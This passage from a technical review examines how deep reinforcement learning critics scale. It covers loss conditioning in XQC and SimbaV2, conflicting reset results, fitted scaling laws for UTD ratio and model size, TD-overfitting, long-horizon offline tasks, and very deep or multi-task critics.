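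Lee and colleagues also widened the critic from 0.3 million to 17.8 million parameters. SimBa and SimbaV2 both improved with size on DMC-Hard. On five hard HumanoidBench tasks, they scored about the same at the smallest size, but SimBa stopped improving at larger sizes while SimbaV2 kept improving.

### XQC and the shape of the loss

Palenicek and colleagues look at the curvature of the critic's loss. The Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives, describes how sharply the loss curves in each direction. Its condition number is the largest curvature divided by the smallest, ignoring signs.

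A high condition number slows down gradient descent. For example, the loss (100x² + y²)/2 has a condition number of 100. A learning rate of 0.01 brings x to zero in one step but shrinks y by only 1%, so halving y takes about 69 steps. A learning rate above 0.02 would make x diverge. If the coefficient were 10 instead of 100, the learning rate could be 0.1, and halving y would take about seven steps. The Adam optimizer, which these agents use, reduces the problem by adapting the step size for each weight.

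Palenicek and colleagues trained critics with batch normalization, layer normalization or neither, with and without weight normalization, and with a squared-error or a cross-entropy loss. They measured the Hessian of all 12 combinations throughout training on "dog trot". Batch normalization and cross-entropy each lowered the Hessian's condition number substantially, and designs with lower condition numbers tended to achieve higher returns. Unlike the simplicity score, these measurements come from real critics as they learn. But they cover only one task, and the components that improve conditioning could also help in other ways.

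Cross-entropy helps partly because it limits the size of the gradient with respect to the prediction. With squared error, that gradient equals the error, which has no upper limit. With cross-entropy, it is the difference between two probability distributions, and its length can never exceed √2, so one very wrong target can't produce a huge update. Palenicek and colleagues also prove an upper limit on the condition number with cross-entropy, but the proof requires enough weight decay, and XQC uses none.

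XQC combines the best components: batch normalization with CrossQ's joint batches, weight normalization and a cross-entropy critic. It uses a plain stack of four layers with 512 units each. On 55 tasks with physical measurements as input, it performed about as well as SimbaV2 on average. On another 15 tasks with camera images, it matched or beat DrQ-v2, the only method it was compared with there, and the gains were largest on humanoids. Its claim to leading results on all 70 tasks is therefore based on roughly matching SimbaV2 and doing at least as well as one older method.

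XQC achieved this with about 4.5 times fewer parameters than SimbaV2 and about a fifth of the computation. SimbaV2 has about 5 million parameters, which implies roughly 1.1 million for XQC, and the layer widths imply about 1 million for a single critic. Making XQC wider or deeper maintained or improved its performance, so size still had some value, but XQC did not need to be as large as SimbaV2 to match it.

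Replacing batch normalization with layer normalization hurt XQC most, followed by switching to squared error and then removing weight normalization. But batch normalization can't be essential in general, because SimbaV2 doesn't use it and had a similarly low condition number on "dog trot".

The two stability explanations, steady norms and good conditioning, are hard to separate. Both networks normalize their features, fix the length of their weights, scale rewards and use a distributional critic, and XQC keeps its effective learning rate nearly constant too. Steady norms and good conditioning may therefore be two measurements of the same improvement. Together they have better support than the simplicity score, because researchers measured them during training. But stability measurements do not explain everything either. Removing single components from the original SimBa network lowered returns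 but barely changed measures such as the share of inactive units.

### Conflicting results on resets and updates

Nauman and colleagues found that their largest critic network nearly matched standard BRO even when trained without resets. But in the SimBa paper, Lee and colleagues report that BRO without resets stayed below 300 points at every UTD ratio they tested.

The experiments differ in at least critic size and tasks. The first used a critic of 26 million parameters, while the second apparently used BRO's standard size of 5 million. Lee and colleagues used DMC-Hard, but only three of Nauman and colleagues' ten tasks come from that set, and five are robot-arm tasks from MetaWorld. Nauman and colleagues also report interquartile means, which ignore the worst quarter of runs. With ten seeds per task, that quarter is 25 of the 100 runs, so even if all 30 runs on the three DMC-Hard tasks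 had failed, only five would have counted. The results are therefore compatible, and they don't show that a large critic can do without resets on the hardest tasks.

Published results also conflict on whether SimBa keeps improving at higher UTD ratios. In the original paper, its performance on DMC-Hard improves as the ratio rises from 2 to 16, even without resets. In the SimbaV2 paper, SimBa without resets levels off at a ratio of 2 on the same tasks and at 1 on the hard HumanoidBench tasks.

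Model size can't explain this, because both papers used the same default network, and the later one followed SimBa's training settings closely. The most likely explanation is that the gain on DMC-Hard is small compared with the variation between runs. In the SimbaV2 paper's main comparison, SimBa scored 0.706 on DMC-Hard at a low UTD ratio and 0.720 at a high one, with a margin of error of up to 0.087. Its average over all 57 tasks rose more clearly, from 0.780 to 0.818, mostly because of MyoSuite and HumanoidBench. Resets may have contributed to that rise, since they helped SimBa at high ratios in both papers. SimbaV2 improved up to a ratio of 8 without resets, and adding them slightly lowered its performance.

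### Camera images and several objectives

*V-Simba* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) adapted the design to camera images. It matched or beat leading methods on 29 tasks with 5.0 million parameters, compared with 7.2 million for DrQ-v2, but only partly solved the hardest DeepMind Control tasks. *Momba* (Štafa, Heiskanen and colleagues, 2026) put SimbaV2's network into an agent that balances competing objectives, and raised the standard measure of the agent's range of solutions by about 132% on seven MuJoCo tasks. Enlarging the agent's original plain network did not help at any size, but with a distributional critic, the plain network did at least as well as the SimbaV2 network with an ordinary critic.

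## Does reinforcement learning now scale like supervised learning?

When researchers say that supervised learning scales, they usually mean that larger networks do better on the same data, that small experiments predict how much better, and that the gains continue as data grow and tasks get harder. For reinforcement learning, these are separate questions. Larger critics with suitable normalization clearly do better on the same data in simulated robot control, though BRO's gains levelled off at about 5 million parameters and XQC matched SimbaV2 with a much smaller network. Small experiments now predict the gains fairly well in the few settings where researchers have tried this. Whether the gains continue depends heavily on how long the task is and what the critic learns from.

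### Predicting how much experience an agent needs

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to small training runs, that predicts performance or the best settings at larger budgets. The best-known ones are power laws for language models, in which each tenfold increase in computation multiplies the model's error by about the same factor. An off-policy agent needs a different formula that also accounts for its UTD ratio.

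Rybkin, Nauman and colleagues (2025), in *Value-Based Deep RL Scales Predictably*, kept the network size fixed and varied the UTD ratio σ. They used SAC, BRO and PQL, an algorithm for running many simulations in parallel, on 12 tasks in total. The number of environment steps D that an agent needed to reach a given return followed

D(σ) ≈ D_min + (β/σ)^α

where D_min is the experience the task requires however many updates the agent makes, and α and β are fitted constants. Suppose D_min is 100,000 steps, the second term is 200,000 steps at a ratio of 1, and α is 0.5. Raising the ratio to 4 halves the second term, so the agent needs 200,000 steps instead of 300,000, but it makes 800,000 updates instead of 300,000. An engineer who knows the constants can work out in advance how much computation it takes to save a given amount of experience.

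The best batch size and learning rate both fell as the UTD ratio rose, each following a power law. Rybkin and colleagues suggest that smaller batches limit overfitting because the agent sees each stored transition less often, and that a lower learning rate slows the weight growth associated with losing the ability to learn. Settings from these formulas worked better across UTD ratios than settings tuned for a ratio of 2. The fitted curves also predicted results left out of the fit, including the best UTD ratio at the two largest budgets. The researchers predicted the resources needed to reach a given return, rather than the return itself, because returns can jump suddenly during training.

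Fu, Rybkin and colleagues (2025) added network size in *Compute-Optimal Scaling for Value-Based Deep RL*. They trained BRO and SimbaV2 with widths from 256 to 4,096 units and UTD ratios from 1 to 8. The total computation C is proportional to the UTD ratio, the model size N and the experience needed:

C ∝ σ × N × D(σ, N)

Doubling the network therefore saves computation only if the agent then needs less than half as much experience. Fu and colleagues fitted the experience needed with one extra term:

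D(σ, N) ≈ D_min + (a/σ)^α + (b/N)^β

This gives a rule for dividing computation between size and updates. Raising either σ or N by 1% adds 1% to the computation per environment step. If the extra updates saved more experience than the extra size, shifting computation towards updates would reduce the experience needed, so at the best division both save the same amount. The best σ and N then follow power laws in the amount of experience allowed above D_min. If α and β were both 0.5, for example, halving that amount would take four times as many updates per step and a network four times as large, or 16 times the computation per step.

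The formula's predictions of how much experience the agent needed were off by an average of 10.0% across four tasks for the settings used in the fit, 14.9% for settings in between and 18.0% for settings outside the fitted range. When Fu and colleagues put all the extra computation into updates, the agent needed 26% more experience than with the recommended division. It needed only 11% more when they put it all into network size, which agrees with BRO's finding that critic size matters more than the number of updates. Many combinations of size and updates performed about equally well, but the best division varied from task to task, so constants fitted on one robot may not suit another.

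### TD-overfitting

The same experiments suggest why larger critics help. Fu and colleagues measured the TD error on transitions from the replay buffer and on transitions held out from training. On a humanoid crawling task, larger critics had lower errors on both, so they were not simply memorizing the buffer. When the batch size grew, critics 256 or 512 units wide had lower training error, but their held-out error stopped improving or rose. Fu and colleagues call this TD-overfitting.

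They attribute this to a small critic sharing its few features among many states. When it fits the targets for one batch, its predictions for other states also change, including those used to compute later targets. A larger batch makes the gradient less noisy, so the critic follows flawed targets more closely. A large critic can correct one prediction with less effect on the rest.

To test whether the targets were the problem, Fu and colleagues trained a "passive" critic alongside the main one. It learned to match the main critic's targets but did not affect them or the agent's behaviour. The size of the main critic, which produced the targets, mattered most. When it was small, even a large passive critic had a high held-out error, but when it was 2,048 units wide, passive critics of 512 or 1,024 units matched its targets quite well.

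The batch size should grow with the network and shrink as the UTD ratio rises. The formula for the best batch size was off by 49% on average, but the error mattered little, because using one fixed batch size required only about 3% more experience.

### Scaling laws in two games

In October 2026, Zheng, Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind also predicted performance, in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*. They trained A2C, an on-policy actor-critic algorithm, on two games with randomly generated levels, the spaceship shooter Starpilot and the survival game Craftax. A2C has no replay buffer, so there is no UTD ratio to choose. They measured model size in operations per frame, so total computation is model size multiplied by the number of frames.

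Zheng and colleagues first searched for good batch sizes and learning rates at budgets up to 10¹⁶ operations. The settings they predicted for 10¹⁷ operations gave returns within about 2% of the best they found. They then trained networks of many widths at budgets up to 10¹⁷ operations. The best model size grew as C^0.44 in Starpilot and C^0.43 in Craftax, where C is the total computation.

With an exponent of 0.43, the best model size grows by a factor of 10^0.43 ≈ 2.7 when computation grows tenfold, and the amount of data grows by the remaining factor, 10^0.57 ≈ 3.7. An influential result for language models is that both should grow equally, by about 3.2 times each, so the split in these games is similar, with more going to data. At 10¹⁸ operations, ten times the largest budget used in the fit, the predicted best model size was 31% too high in Starpilot and 3% too high in Craftax. In both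 games, a model of the predicted size performed almost as well as the best one.

Zheng and colleagues used Elo scores, which come from chess, to predict performance. They ran every agent on the same 1,024 levels and compared agents in pairs, with the higher return on a level counting as a win. An Elo lead of d points corresponds to a win rate of 1/(1 + 10^(−d/400)). Each tenfold increase in computation added 241 points in Starpilot and 224 in Craftax, so an agent with ten times the computation of another should beat it on roughly 80% of levels.

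At ten times the fitted budget, the predicted scores were off by 41 and 45 points, or about 6 percentage points of win rate. At 100 times the fitted budget, both were about 80 points too high, or 11 percentage points. In Craftax, increasing compute from 10¹⁸ to 10¹⁹ operations added 98 points instead of the predicted 224. The gains may have started to flatten there, but Zheng and colleagues tried only one model size at the largest budget, and another might have done better.

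Average return was much harder to predict. In Starpilot, a formula for return fitted the small runs but extrapolated poorly, and in Craftax it did not fit even the small runs. The size of a game's rewards need not reflect how much the agent has learned, whereas Elo depends only on which agent did better. But Elo is relative, so an engineer can't use it to tell how often a robot will fall.

The largest Craftax run scored 54.0%, compared with 20.6% for the previous best published result. It used 135 billion frames, about 34 times the 4 billion used by the earlier agent. Zheng and colleagues aimed to make the best use of computation, so the record gives little evidence about sample efficiency.

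Craftax also had a range where the trend reversed. The larger of two models did better at 10¹⁴ operations, the smaller one at 3 × 10¹⁴, and the larger one again at 10¹⁵. Zheng and colleagues link this to the game's first level, where fighting enemies is optional but rewarded, and the entrance to the more rewarding dungeon is hard to reach. The agents first learned to fight, then learned to enter the dungeon and largely stopped fighting, which freed part of the network for the new skill. Extra capacity was therefore of little use during this switch, and the smaller model could process more frames for the same computation. The agents' success rates at both skills fit this account. Because such reversals depend on a game's rewards, Zheng and colleagues doubt that one scaling law can hold for every environment.

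These laws may not hold for CrossQ, BRO or SimBa, which researchers use mainly for off-policy robot control. Zheng and colleagues used layer normalization throughout A2C's networks and did not test the networks without it.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of problems a pretrained language model solves follows an S-shaped curve as compute grows, and that the early part of a run predicts where the curve will level off. This result may not carry over to agents trained from scratch, because a pretrained model can already solve some of the problems and the method scores whole answers instead of training a critic on its own predictions.

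### More data and longer tasks

Most comparisons of CrossQ, BRO and SimBa stop at about a million steps. *Principled Analysis of Deep Reinforcement Learning Evaluation and Design Paradigms* (Korkmaz, 2026) found that the ranking of Atari algorithms after 100,000 interactions does not reliably match their ranking after 200 million frames.

More data does not always help either. In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) studied offline reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed dataset. They tested four standard methods on four long simulated tasks: moving eight cubes, two button puzzles for a robot arm, and a giant maze for a humanoid. The datasets had up to a billion transitions, 1,000 times the usual number. No method solved all the tasks, and all four failed completely with the cubes. Success rates often levelled off far below 100%.

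Park and colleagues found that larger networks were not enough. They enlarged an offline version of SAC 35-fold, to 591 million parameters, which took eight days to train. Performance improved on some tasks, but it often levelled off again and sometimes fell. The data probably did not cause this, because the standard methods could solve versions of the tasks with fewer objects, using data collected in the same way.

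Park and colleagues blame the horizon, the number of steps over which the agent has to plan. They tested this on a simulated combination lock with up to 4,096 states in a row. In each state, one action moves the agent forward and the other sends it back to the start. A critic with one-step targets has to pass information about the goal back through up to 4,096 predictions, each of which can add an error. With 64-step targets, which add up 64 observed rewards before using a prediction, the information passes through at most 64 predictions.

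The two critics had similar TD errors, but the one-step critic's values were much further from the truth, and these value errors grew with distance from the goal. Enlarging the one-step critic gave little or no improvement. A low TD error therefore does not guarantee accurate values. This is also a reason to be cautious about the held-out TD errors that Fu and colleagues measured.

Multi-step targets helped on several of the four robot tasks, with no change in network size. Splitting the actor into one part that chooses intermediate goals and another that reaches them helped on different tasks. SHARSA, which combines both ideas, was the only method to make real progress on all four tasks, but no method mastered them all. BRO had gained nothing from multi-step targets, perhaps because its locomotion tasks give a reward at nearly every step, so reward information has to pass back through fewer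 steps.

A multi-step target is also affected by any bad actions in the stored data. *Horizon-Scalable Q-Learning* (Xu, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends the target only through actions whose value, as estimated by the critic, is at least as high as that of several alternatives. On six groups of simulated tasks, after offline training and further practice, its agent had an average success rate of 0.74, compared with 0.49 for the best standard TD method.

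### Other training signals

Networks can grow much further when the critic does not learn from its own predictions. In *1000 Layer Networks for Self-Supervised RL*, Wang, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) used contrastive learning to teach simulated robots to reach goals. One part of the critic turns a state and action into a vector, and another part turns a goal into a vector. Training brings the two vectors together if the robot later reached that goal in the same episode, and pushes them apart if the goal comes from a different episode. This is a classification problem whose answers come from recorded experience, so errors cannot build up through a chain of predictions.

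In networks with residual connections and layer normalization, increasing depth from 4 layers to as many as 64 improved performance by a factor of 2 to 50, depending on the task. The improvement often came in jumps. With 4 layers, a humanoid agent threw itself towards the goal. It walked there upright with 16 layers, and with 256 it learned to vault over a wall in a maze. The deepest critics had 1,024 layers, but the actor stayed at 512 because its loss exploded at greater depth. SAC and TD3 gained nothing from more than 4 layers on these tasks, and sometimes got worse.

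However, contrastive learning does not remove every limit. One of the standard methods that failed on Park and colleagues' cube tasks was contrastive, although it did much better than the others in the humanoid maze. Wang and colleagues also found little benefit from deeper networks when they trained their agents offline.

One of their experiments suggests why collecting new data matters. They trained a deep and a shallow network on the experience of a third agent. When the third agent had a deep network and explored well, the deep learner did much better than the shallow one. When the third agent had a shallow network and explored poorly, both learners did badly. So a larger network may need the better data that a larger network collects.

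TD learning can also support very large critics if they learn many tasks at once. *Bigger, Regularized, Categorical* (Nauman, Cygan and colleagues, 2025) introduced BRC, which trains a single agent on up to about 80 tasks. BRC uses BRO's critic architecture with a cross-entropy loss, scales each task's rewards separately, and gives the network a learned vector that identifies the task. The critic's targets still include its own predictions, but the targets draw on much more varied experience than in single-task training.

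On nine humanoid tasks, separate critics for each task stopped improving at about 64 million parameters, while a shared critic was still improving beyond 250 million. On a set of 80 tasks with 12 kinds of robot, a critic with a billion parameters needed the least experience of the four sizes tested. Varied data alone did not produce these gains, since a plain network without normalization got worse as it grew, even when trained on many tasks. The single-task critics stopped improving at more than ten times the size at which BRO levelled off, so BRO's plateau was not a general limit of TD learning.

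BRC's results are compatible with those of Park and colleagues, because BRC was trained on more tasks, while Park and colleagues made the tasks longer. BRC also did nearly 20% better when it collected its own data than when it learned offline. But the difference between online and offline learning can't fully explain why Park and colleagues' agents stopped improving, because their datasets covered the tasks well and methods with shorter chains of predictions learned much more from the same data.
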